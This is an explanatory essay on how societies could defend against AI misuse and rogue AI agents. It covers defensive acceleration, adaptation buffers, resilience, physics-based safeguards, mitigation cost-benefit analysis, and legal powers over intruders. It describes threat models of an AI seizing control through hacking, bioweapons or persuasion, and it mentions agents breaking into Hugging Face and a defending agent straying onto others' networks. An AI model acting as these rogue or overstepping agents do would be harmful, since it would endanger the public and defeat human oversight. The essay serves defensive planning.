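In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that some technologies help attackers more and others help defenders more, and that people should develop the second kind faster. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he doesn't want a society's safety to depend on a small group with great power.

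He divides defence into a physical and an informational half:

- Physical defence covers large things such as food and power supplies, and small ones such as viruses. Air filters and vaccines are defences against viruses.
- Informational defence consists of cyber defence, where people easily agree on who the attacker is, and "info-defense", where they may not. A stolen password is a matter for cyber defence and a political rumour for info-defense.

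One of his favourite examples of info-defense is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X and favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of.

Buterin argues that good defences reduce the need for coercion. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to violate people's privacy to catch each hacker. This gives protection and mitigation a political advantage as well as a practical one, since prevention usually gives more power to police and intelligence agencies.

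Several partial defences can also be enough when combined. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 2.5 others. If better air filtering halves this number to 1.25, the epidemic still grows. If masks and staying at home then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.75 and the epidemic dies out, without anyone having to find the person who released the virus.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, applies the idea to an AI that tries to take over the world. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other, and he matches these routes with cyber, biological and informational defences respectively. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A cloud company would then have a strong reason to secure its servers. As with AI developers, the threat of liability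 would be weaker for owners that could not pay the damages, such as a small clinic.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. If an AI far more capable than people is only a few years away, the world can't rebuild its infrastructure first. As a fallback if liability is not enough, he describes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own army.

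Such a pause could stop copies of a rogue agent in large data centres but not on consumer devices, which he would exempt. He considers both liability and the pause temporary measures, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Adaptation buffers

There is usually a delay between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point when almost anyone can run one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to prepare.

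Suppose a leading company's model learns to break into hospital systems in January, and anyone can download a similar model a year later. If hospitals need 18 months to improve their security, they are exposed for six months. A government could close this gap by delaying the spread of such models for six months. Researchers could also close it by predicting the capability six months before it appears, so that hospitals start earlier.

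Toner supports both but opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly that controls would have to cover more and more people. If nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year, she argues, inspectors could at first watch the few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

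The buffer may be short. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed American officials and bankers in April 2026. Franco (2026) reports in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* that companies were soon using downloadable Chinese models with similar abilities. If dangerous abilities spread within months, a hospital that waits for the first warning before ordering new equipment will probably be too late. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly.

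### Resilience instead of restricting access

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In a second essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

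Some argue that restricting access to AI models relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails, and a society that relied on it is unprepared. Maintaining the restriction would also require more and more control, such as licences for new models and limits on what researchers may publish. Resilience spreads the defences among many organisations, so one failure does less damage.

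Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from software that finds flaws automatically. Fuzzers, for example, send a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers have long worked on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download them. Yet defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition can be painful, as it was when early internet worms overwhelmed defenders for a time.

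The comparison is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer only finds flaws, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face also planned the break-in. Defenders also have to install fixes, and many schools, hospitals and small companies have nobody to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want security testing to be funded in these places too.

Their argument is compatible with most of the checks that could stop a rogue agent from obtaining resources. They object to restricting who may use AI models but support better screening of DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials.

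### Where the frameworks classify measures differently

Bernardi and colleagues classify measures by their place in the chain of harm, while Buterin classifies them by the kind of technology. The table shows how each scheme classifies four measures. Some placements are inferred from the schemes' general definitions.

| Measure | Bernardi and colleagues | Buterin | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
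| Backup power for hospitals | Remedy | Physical defence | Mitigation |
| Proof that a new account belongs to a person | Avoidance | Cyber defence | Protection |
| Repairing flaws in software | Defence | Cyber defence | Protection |
| Pausing AI chips worldwide | Not adaptation, because it limits AI capabilities | A temporary measure that gives defenders time | Response, during an emergency |

Buterin calls resilient infrastructure, such as backup power, the most underrated defensive technology of its kind, but Bernardi and colleagues class it as remedy rather than defence because it matters only after an attack has done damage. Offline backups were similarly hard to place in the older schemes.

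### Limits that no intelligence can argue away

Hardening infrastructure may help even against an AI far more capable than people. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that such an AI must still obey the laws of mathematics and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

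In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. The more capable they assume AIvan to be, the more safeguards they add. They move their encryption keys to a machine without a network connection and shield it so that it does not leak radio signals. They then switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally to a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

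For example, if the message is the digit 7 and the pad's key is 5, Alice adds them and sends the last digit of the sum, which is 2. Bob subtracts the key to recover the 7. AIvan sees only the 2, and because every key from 0 to 9 was equally likely, so is every possible message. However intelligent AIvan is, it can't work out the message, because the 2 contains no information about it.

AIvan could still steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, or splitting a secret among them. If AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading any one person, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three who must agree. This assumes the three decide independently, but an argument that persuades one may persuade the others. If AIvan makes 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10%, but each failure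 gives somebody an opportunity to report it.

The same principle applies to physical switches. If someone has to turn a handle to close a circuit, an AI can't close it through software, although it may be able to deceive that person.

Sceptics can point out that people have already defeated safeguards like these. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Securing every power station, water company and weapon is also much harder than securing one message, and the AI could attack before that work is finished. A new scientific discovery might also enable an attack that nobody had prepared for.

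Even so, hardening seems worth trying because, like other protective measures, it works whoever the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want the safeguards to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but do not promise that the safeguards would hold forever.

### An agent that keeps trying

These proposals mostly concern misuse by people. Toner writes that her argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience against misuse, and Bernardi and colleagues' example of loss of control does not involve an escaped agent. Only Buterin and the RAND researchers deal directly with an AI that attacks on its own.

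A criminal gang may run out of money or decide that it has stolen enough, but a rogue agent that nobody stops can keep trying for as long as it has computing power. If it has a fixed chance of succeeding each month, however small, it will almost certainly succeed eventually.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each month of carrying out a catastrophic attack, and better security halves this to 5%. The table shows the chance that the agent succeeds before defenders stop it, assuming that each month it makes its attempt before they try to stop it.

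| Agent's chance of success each month | Defenders' chance of stopping it each month | Chance that the agent succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 40% | 22% |

Delaying an attack is valuable mainly when defenders use the extra time. If nobody is looking for the agent, better security only delays the attack, from about 10 months to about 20 on average. If defenders are looking for it, the same improvement lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 36% to 21%, about as much as doubling their chance of finding the agent would.

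In practice, the agent's chances of success would rise if it learned from its failures and fall if defenders repaired each weakness it revealed. Many attacks would also be less than catastrophic, and backups and spare supplies would reduce the harm from each of them, however often the agent tried.

### What governments and funders have started

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 to address these risks. According to Franco, it creates a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release their most advanced models, and puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to repair first. The review gives the government up to a month of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, and the clearinghouse is a way to use that time. A month is enough to repair some urgent flaws but not to replace a hospital's old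 equipment.

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing before the order, found little concrete federal action on resilience. They mention a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks. They also consider OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find flaws in their own software.

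Some private funders already support defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, started a programme for defensive acceleration in 2024 with an option to invest $250,000 in each company, according to 80,000 Hours. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports work on air quality, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. These programmes are small compared with the task of securing a country's infrastructure.

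Civil defence has received less attention in the United States than in Sweden or Taiwan, which Franco recommends as models. American regions usually send help to each other after a disaster, but an AI attack could strike many regions at once, leaving nobody to send it. He suggests local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, and hospitals that can work without their normal computers. He would also follow a military rule and give each essential service a main system and three backups. The third backup should not share a weakness with the others, so a paper procedure may be better than another computer.

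Many of these measures would be useful even if no rogue agent ever appeared. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such spending "no regret" investment, and adds that societies must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

### How much agency adaptation needs

Adaptation requires people to choose actions that nobody listed beforehand, mostly during planning. They have to imagine how an agent might attack a water company and decide which repairs to pay for. Once they have installed a generator or a manual valve, using it requires no judgement about the attacker.

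Most of these measures also do not have to change in response to the agent's moves during an attack, but people do have to revise them between attacks as the agent finds new methods. The purpose of the three-step cycle is to make these revisions.

Speed is seldom a reason to use an AI agent to prepare society, because preparation takes months or years. Software repairs are the main exception, since a rogue agent might exploit a new flaw within hours. A non-agentic AI could find the flaw and draft the repair, and ordinary software could install it on machines whose owners had agreed in advance. People would still have to test repairs for systems such as hospital ventilators, where a faulty update could do as much harm as an attack.

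## What spending on mitigation returns, against nature and against an adversary

Money that a government spends on generators, stronger buildings and spare medicines is not available for anything else. Economists have estimated what such spending returns against floods, storms and earthquakes, and most of their results favour spending more. But similar measures may return much less against an attacker, which, unlike a storm, can study the defences and choose its targets.

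### How to calculate a benefit–cost ratio

A benefit–cost ratio is the value of the harm that a measure should prevent, divided by the cost of the measure. A ratio above 1 means that the measure is worth its cost. Apart from the cost, the calculation needs four numbers:

- the chance that the event happens in a given year;
- the loss that the measure would avoid if it did;
- the number of years that the measure lasts;
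- the discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year that people have to wait for it.

Suppose a town spends $1m to raise a school above flood level. Each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that would have done $10m of damage to the old building and does none to the raised one. The average saving is $100,000 a year. For a discount rate r and a life of n years, the total benefit is

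yearly saving × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

| Life of the school | Ratio at a 3% discount rate | Ratio at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 75 years | 3.0 | 1.4 |

At a 7% discount rate, the additional 25 years hardly matter, because a dollar saved in year 60 is worth less than two cents today, compared with 17 cents at 3%.

### Six to one for grants, eleven to one for building codes

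The best-known American estimates come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019). The institute examined 23 years of grants from FEMA and two other federal agencies. The grants paid for work such as demolishing houses that often flooded, adding storm shutters and safe rooms, strengthening buildings against earthquakes and replacing roofs that burn easily. The grants cost $27.4bn and should eventually save $157.9bn, or about $6 for each dollar spent.

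| Benefit of the grants | Value |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths, injuries and cases of post-traumatic stress | $68.1bn |
| Less damage to property | $58.1bn |
| Lower living expenses for displaced people, and less direct interruption of business | $12.9bn |
| Lower insurance costs | $10.5bn |
| Less indirect interruption of business | $6.3bn |
| Less loss of public services | $2.0bn |

The ratio of benefit to cost was about 7 for river floods, 5 for wind, and 3 for both earthquakes and wildfires. These figures depend a good deal on the price that economists put on deaths and injuries. Without that, the overall ratio is still 3.3. For wind, however, safety makes up $62bn of the $70bn benefit in the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), and the remaining $8bn would not cover the $13.6bn cost of the grants.

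Modern building codes had a higher return, about 11 to 1. The institute compared one year's new buildings under the 2018 model codes with the same buildings under the standards of about 1990. The newer rules add about $1.2bn, or 1%, to construction costs and save roughly $13bn. Altering existing private buildings returned about 4 to 1, probably because it costs more to strengthen a building later than to build it strong at the start.

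### Preparedness spending and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated a higher return by comparing American counties instead of assessing projects. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for changes that affected the whole country. When preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms was 1% higher, disaster damage in the current term was about 0.105% lower. The extra spending was $6.7m and the reduction in damage was $49.4m, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within four years.

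The benefits continue after that, but they shrink. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the interest rate is 4% a year and that flood walls and other projects lose 6% of their effect each year. On those assumptions, each four-year term's benefit is worth about a third less than the one before, and the total benefit is about $15 per dollar spent.

They also found that voters gave presidents little reason to spend on preparedness. In elections from 1988 to 2004, the president's party gained about one vote for every $27,000 of disaster relief, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Only relief paid directly to individuals seemed to win votes. This may be because people can see a relief cheque but not the damage that a flood wall prevented.

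The 2035 Initiative's later study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that voters are more interested in preparedness than earlier work suggested. Both findings may be right if people approve of preparedness but seldom base their vote on it. Spending against rogue AI agents could be even harder to defend at an election, because voters may not see it working as easily as they can see a wall holding back a river.

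### Reasons to doubt the averages

A high average doesn't mean the next project will do as well. If a government pays for the most urgent projects first, the remaining ones will return less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge about their own estimate. The institute's examples also include some lucky timing. Anheuser-Busch spent $11m strengthening a Californian brewery just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and, by the institute's account, saved $2bn. A fair estimate would include every company that did the same work and never had an earthquake.

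An average can also hide projects that wasted money. If ten projects cost $1m each, and six save $10m apiece while the other four save nothing, the overall ratio is still 6. The institute's figures for wind grants range from about 3.5 for shutters on ordinary public buildings to 8 for school gyms that double as storm shelters.

Some of the differences between studies come from their methods. The institute's original study put the return on FEMA's grants at 4 to 1, according to PreventionWeb's *National Institute of Building Sciences issues new report*. The 2018 edition put it at 6 to 1, but EESI's *It's Payback Time* explains that this edition assumed a building life of 75 years instead of 50 and used a better flood model. The increase therefore doesn't show that newer projects were better.

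The main results also use a discount rate based on the cost of borrowing. The institute repeated its calculations at 3% and 7%, and has asked whether the 7% rate that federal budget officials required makes "economic and ethical sense". In the school example, raising the rate from 3% to 7% roughly halves the ratio.

The study's sponsors also had an interest in the answer. They included the agencies that gave the grants and the International Code Council, which publishes the model codes. The National Institute of Building Sciences insists in its full report, *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), that the sponsors supplied only data and expertise.

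These doubts are good reasons not to estimate the savings from a new mitigation budget by multiplying it by six, though they don't make mitigation look like a bad investment in general.

### FEMA's grants since 2025

The US government cut mitigation spending in April 2025, when FEMA cancelled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a programme that pays for projects such as flood walls before a disaster, and called it "wasteful and ineffective". The decision halted about $3.6bn in funding, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). It left two towns in Washington state without $84m for levees meant to protect 5,100 properties, according to The Daily World's *FEMA required to restore billions in disaster mitigation funding* (2026).

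A group of states sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful. The states had not asked him to order FEMA to award any particular grant, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025). After he issued another order in March 2026, FEMA invited applications for $1bn.

Funding has been slow since then. A GAO report in September put the national backlog at $2.2bn, according to CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (2026). A GAO director told CBS that many projects could not continue because their costs had doubled. Doubling a project's cost would cut a ratio of 6 to 3, and the town remains exposed while it waits.

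By November 2026 FEMA was offering $400m to reduce flooding but was also shifting responsibility to local governments (Lawrence, 2026, *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*). Later that month it approved a further $1.4bn, of which $383m was for reducing future risks, according to Report.az's *US approves disaster recovery funding across 48 states* (2026). Most of the rest was for repairs and other costs of past disasters.

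Some of this work would also help against a rogue agent. WFTV's *FEMA announces nearly $400 million for Florida disaster recovery projects* (2026) reports one award of more than $13.6m to the city of Cape Coral for 48 backup generators at wastewater pumping stations.

### When the attack moves next door

The estimates for natural hazards do not have to allow for displacement, because no one directs a flood at the towns without flood walls.

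Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10m. A security measure costing $50,000 a year would stop the attack. The average saving is $200,000 a year, so the ratio of savings to cost is 4. Suppose also that 75% of the attacks the measure prevents hit another company instead, with no such defence and just as much to lose. The first company still saves $200,000 a year, but society saves only $50,000, so the ratio for society is 1.

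If p is the yearly chance of an attack, L the loss, C the yearly cost of the measure and d the share of prevented attacks that move elsewhere, then

society's ratio = p × L × (1 − d) ÷ C

The break-even probability is the yearly chance of attack at which the ratio is exactly 1, or C ÷ (L × (1 − d)).

| Share of prevented attacks that move | Company's ratio | Society's ratio | Break-even probability for society |
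|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 4 | 0.4 | 5% |

Displacement can make a good private investment harmful to others. If the 75% moved to a hospital where each attack did $20m of damage, the hospital's average loss would rise by $300,000 a year while the company saved $200,000.

Attackers do not always switch targets so easily. The second target may offer them less, and some will give up. If every company adopts the measure, attackers have no undefended company to switch to, and society's ratio should go back towards 4. They can then adapt only by changing their method.

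### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-known evidence that attackers change their methods comes from airport security. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and in 1978 the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after the detectors were installed. His study did not look at what hijackers might have done instead.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several kinds of transnational terrorism together, using quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each kind of attack from recent numbers of every kind, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. This method can show whether two kinds of attack are substitutes, meaning terrorists do more of one when the other becomes harder, or complements, which rise and fall together.

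The summary of *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Enders found that other complicated attacks replaced hijackings about one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

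If other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, the detectors did not reduce the total number of attacks. They could still have been worthwhile, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full aircraft. Conversely, the National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that terrorists who avoided protected buildings and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but done more human harm.

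A review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality research on whether counterterrorism works. According to the review, metal detectors do reduce hijackings, and displacement is possible. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain, so the 75% in the example above is only illustrative.

How readily a rogue AI agent would switch targets depends on what it wants. An agent looking for any computer to run on has thousands of similar targets and can try another with little effort. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted information that they thought only Hugging Face had, so another company would have been a poor substitute.

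### Break-even analysis

Even without displacement, a benefit–cost ratio requires a probability, and for terrorism nobody has a reliable one. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use four variables: the damage from a successful attack, its likelihood, the share of the risk that a security measure removes, and the measure's cost. An analyst who doesn't know the likelihood can work out how high it would have to be to justify the cost:

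break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (damage per attack × share of risk removed)

Annual domestic counterterrorism spending in the United States was about $25bn before the September 2001 attacks and rose by about $75bn over the following decade, according to *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. To justify the increase, the extra security would have had to deal with 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year causing $100m in losses each, or 167 causing $1bn each (*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*). These figures are consistent with the extra spending removing 45% of the risk, since $75bn ÷ ($100m × 0.45) is 1,667.

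Nieman Watchdog explains that the lower damage figure is an estimate for the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square. By the same reckoning, the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, did at most $5bn of damage, and there would have had to be more than 30 such attacks a year to justify the increase in spending. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large.

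The conclusion is convincing for attacks of this size, and it would be stronger if some prevented attacks moved elsewhere. If half did, the spending would have to prevent about 3,300 attacks to be justified, rather than 1,667. The conclusion is less convincing for very large attacks. If each attack cost $1tn, preventing one every six years would justify the spending, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether anyone could carry out such an attack.

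The same calculation works with lives. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) values a life at $15m, so a $72bn budget would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to break even. It reports that Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because more people might have died without the spending.

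Analysts can also compare two measures without knowing how often attacks happen. Stewart and Mueller (2012) considered cutting the US air marshal budget from $1.2bn a year to $300m, and spending more on armed pilots and on extra barriers that protect the cockpit when its door is open. The package would cost about $360m a year in total. If it protected aircraft as well as the existing measures did, it would be the better choice however often hijackers attacked.

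Suppose that better backups and repair teams cost a country $2bn a year and would remove 40% of the damage from a $100bn attack by rogue agents. The spending would break even if the probability of such an attack were 5% a year. If the same measures already save $1.5bn a year by reducing damage from ordinary cyberattacks and storms, only $0.5bn is left to justify, and the break-even probability falls to 1.25% a year, or one attack in 80 years.

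### Measures that help wherever the attack lands

A measure displaces attacks only if it changes the attacker's choice. Better locks do this because they make success less likely. An offline backup mostly reduces the victim's loss. An agent that wants a hospital's computing power gains just as much whether or not the hospital has backed up its records, so the backup gives it no reason to attack a different target. Extortion is an exception, because a victim that can restore its own data is less likely to pay.

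Shared repair capacity avoids the problem more completely. Suppose 100 companies each have a 2% yearly chance of a $10m attack, for an average of two attacks a year. A shared team of engineers costs $1m a year and restores systems fast enough to reduce each loss to $8m. The team saves $4m a year, four times its cost, and that ratio stays the same if the agent moves to another company. The ratio would fall if the agent struck 50 companies on the same day, since the team could not help them all at once.

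Prevention also protects every target. A rogue agent that defenders have deleted cannot move next door, although one surviving copy can.

Evaluators of any mitigation measure should count harm across all likely targets. The study of armoured vehicles in Iraq did something similar by counting deaths in whole units instead of survival in single explosions.

### The missing numbers for rogue AI agents

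Nobody knows how often rogue agents will attack, and the tests of summer 2026 are a poor guide because they ran without the usual safeguards. Engineers can estimate how often a river floods from decades of measurements, but AI models change within months, so even a good estimate for rogue agents would soon be out of date.

The distribution of losses is also unknown. The incidents so far have done limited damage, so they are weak evidence about the worst cases, which may account for most of the expected loss. If 99 incidents cost $1m each and one costs $10bn, the average is about $101m, but an estimate based only on the first 99 would be $1m.

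Irreversible harm is the hardest to include in a cost-benefit calculation. At $15m a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $120,000tn, so a measure that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $120m a year. Almost any proposal could pass this test, because nobody can check a claim about one chance in a billion. Discounting can have the opposite effect. At a 7% annual discount rate, a catastrophe a century from now counts for about 1/870 of its full size, so a permanent loss of control at that date would look like a modest problem.

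A government could instead set a limit on the yearly probability of an irreversible disaster and look for the cheapest way to stay below it, as safety regulators do for some dams and nuclear power stations. It would still need to estimate that probability. AI developers and testers could help by reporting every escape or break-in, including harmless ones, along with the number of runs in which one could have happened.

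## How private owners and the state divide the work

The organisation that pays for a security measure often gets only part of the benefit, so a society has to decide who should pay. In most countries, owners protect their own computer systems and the state pursues attackers. Governments developed this arrangement to deal with criminals and spies. It works less well for rogue AI agents, because the company that developed an agent may own the machines the agent attacks from and hold the best evidence of what it did.

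### What owners do and what states do

A power company hardens its own systems, monitors them for intruders and restores them after an attack. It knows its equipment better than any government department does, and can make most changes without asking anyone.

States have powers that companies lack. They can intercept foreign communications, arrest suspects and attack servers abroad, as Cyber Command does. They can also compel a company to hand over evidence or disconnect a customer.

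Owners and states depend on each other for information. A company may not know that a foreign group is preparing an attack until an intelligence agency warns it, and the police may not know that the attack has happened until the company reports it.

### The claim that 85% of US infrastructure is private

American officials often say that private companies own 85% of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. People have used the figure to argue for leaving security decisions to companies. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, traces it to the 2002 National Strategy for Homeland Security, which gives no source. The claim also changed as people repeated it. Lawfare's *Is It Really 85 Percent?* quotes a senator who said in 2004 that the private sector controlled 85 to 90% of the nation's "cyber-infrastructure", which is different from critical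 infrastructure.

Three students at George Washington University, whom Rosenzweig advised, checked the figure for water, non-nuclear energy and food, and found that it varies by sector and by what one counts. In Florida, private companies own 77% of water utilities, but the 23% that are public serve 92% of the population. According to Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial systems, the students' data show that public utilities also serve 82% of people in California, 91% in New York and 95% in Texas.

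The claim is closer to the truth for energy, where CISA puts private ownership at more than 80%, according to the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. For infrastructure as a whole, the evidence supports only the vaguer statement in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that "much" of it is private.

A programme to protect water supplies from a rogue agent would deal mainly with local governments, and one for electricity mainly with private companies. Peterson writes that water utilities generally lag far behind the large private electricity, oil and gas companies in security, so public ownership doesn't guarantee better protection.

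### Why a company may refuse a good investment

Suppose a security measure costs a company $1m and avoids an expected loss of $3m, of which the company would bear $0.6m and other people $2.4m. Buying the measure would leave the company $0.4m worse off, so it declines, even though society would gain $2m.

A government can try to change the company's decision in several ways.

| Remedy | Company's gain or loss from the measure | Does it buy? |
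|---|---|---|
| None | –$0.4m | No |
| Mandate | –$0.4m | Yes, if it expects to pay more than $0.4m in fines for refusing |
| Liability for all the harm | +$2m | Yes |
| Insurance for its own losses only | –$0.4m at best | No |
| Liability and insurance together | Up to +$2m | Yes, if the insurer rewards good security |
| Subsidy of $0.5m | +$0.1m | Yes |

A mandate does not require anyone to prove who caused which harm, but the same rule has to suit many different companies. If a $1m measure avoids only $0.5m of loss at a smaller firm, requiring it there wastes $0.5m.

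Liability lets each company judge which measures are worth buying, and it can work even if victims recover only part of their losses. In this example, the company buys the measure if it expects to pay more than a sixth of the $2.4m. But victims of a rogue agent may be unable to show whose weak security let it in, and a small firm may go bankrupt before paying them.

An insurer that covers only the company's own losses saves at most $0.6m from the measure, so it has no reason to cut the premium by more than that. If the company is liable for the whole $3m, the insurer has a much stronger reason to inspect the company's security and lower the premium if its defences are good. Insurers may still refuse to cover losses from an agent that could strike thousands of their clients on the same day.

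Subsidies need no proof of fault either, but some of the money goes to companies that would have bought the measure anyway. If a government gives $0.5m each to 100 companies, and 60 of them would have bought the measure without it, $30m of the $50m buys no extra protection.

Mandates seem best for basic measures that nearly every owner needs, such as replacing default passwords. Liability is better suited to AI developers with large assets. A small water utility that cannot afford the work will probably need a subsidy, whatever the law requires.

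### What a victim may legally do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not let victims strike back. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) explain in *Cyber Offense* that companies have wide freedom to act on their own networks but risk prosecution once they act on anyone else's.

If an intruder is stealing a company's files, the company can legally lure it to a fake website and record its traffic. The company can also hide a digital tripwire in a file, which sends a signal when somebody opens the file on the company's network. If the tripwire keeps sending signals from the intruder's own computer, the company may be breaking the law. Wiping the intruder's server is almost certainly a crime, even if the company has good reasons for doing it.

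The law also lets bystanders, such as customers who share a cloud machine with the attacker, sue a company whose counterattack harms them.

A defending AI agent could break these rules without anyone intending it to. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to act against intruders on its owner's network but crosses into somebody else's machines. The organisation that deployed the agent, the network's operator and the software's developer could then each be liable. A company that uses such an agent should therefore make it technically unable to leave the network, since an instruction to stay inside may not be enough.

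Companies can also seek orders from a civil court. Microsoft obtained its order against TrickBot partly by arguing that the criminals had violated copyright and trademark law. In 2026 Google used court orders to take down dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through home internet connections. A rogue agent is not a legal person, so a company would presumably have to sue its unknown operators or seek an order against the firms hosting it.

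### How the FBI deleted PlugX

The state can remove malicious software from private computers if a judge allows it. Hackers working for the Chinese government used a version of a program called PlugX to control thousands of Windows computers and steal from them, mostly without the owners' knowledge. The Justice Department describes how officials removed it from computers in the United States:

1. The French security company Sekoia.io, working with French police, found a way to send infected computers a command that made PlugX delete itself.
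2. The FBI tested the command and established that it did not disturb the computers' normal functions or collect the contents of files.
3. In August 2024 prosecutors obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania.
4. By 3 January 2025, when the last warrant expired, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.
5. The FBI began notifying the owners through their internet providers.

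Officials disclosed the operation only in January, according to The Record, presumably to avoid warning the hackers. The American warrants covered only computers in the United States. Ten other countries worked under a separate legal framework, which led to deletion commands for 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

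The warrants solved the problem of owners who don't know about an infection or don't answer. But the clean-up took about five months, and a rogue agent could spread far in that time. Like the removal of Emotet, the clean-up also worked only because the malicious software executed the commands it received.

Blocking an intruder can be a good first step when deleting it is difficult. In an operation against Russian military intelligence, the Justice Department got a court's permission to change the firewall rules on hijacked routers. This reversible change locked the hackers out until the owners could secure the routers. Prosecutors could draft applications for measures like this before an emergency, so that a judge could consider one in hours rather than weeks.

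### Proposals to let companies strike back

Some American politicians want companies to pursue attackers themselves. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019, never reached a floor vote, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. It would have let victims break into an attacker's systems to disrupt an attack or watch the attacker. Lawfare points out that victims could then have targeted anyone from ordinary criminals to the most capable state hackers.

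More recent bills would revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to authorise private ships to seize enemy vessels. A 2025 bill did not get out of committee, according to The National (2026). Senator Mike Lee introduced another in July 2026. It would require companies to post a bond and log everything they do, according to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

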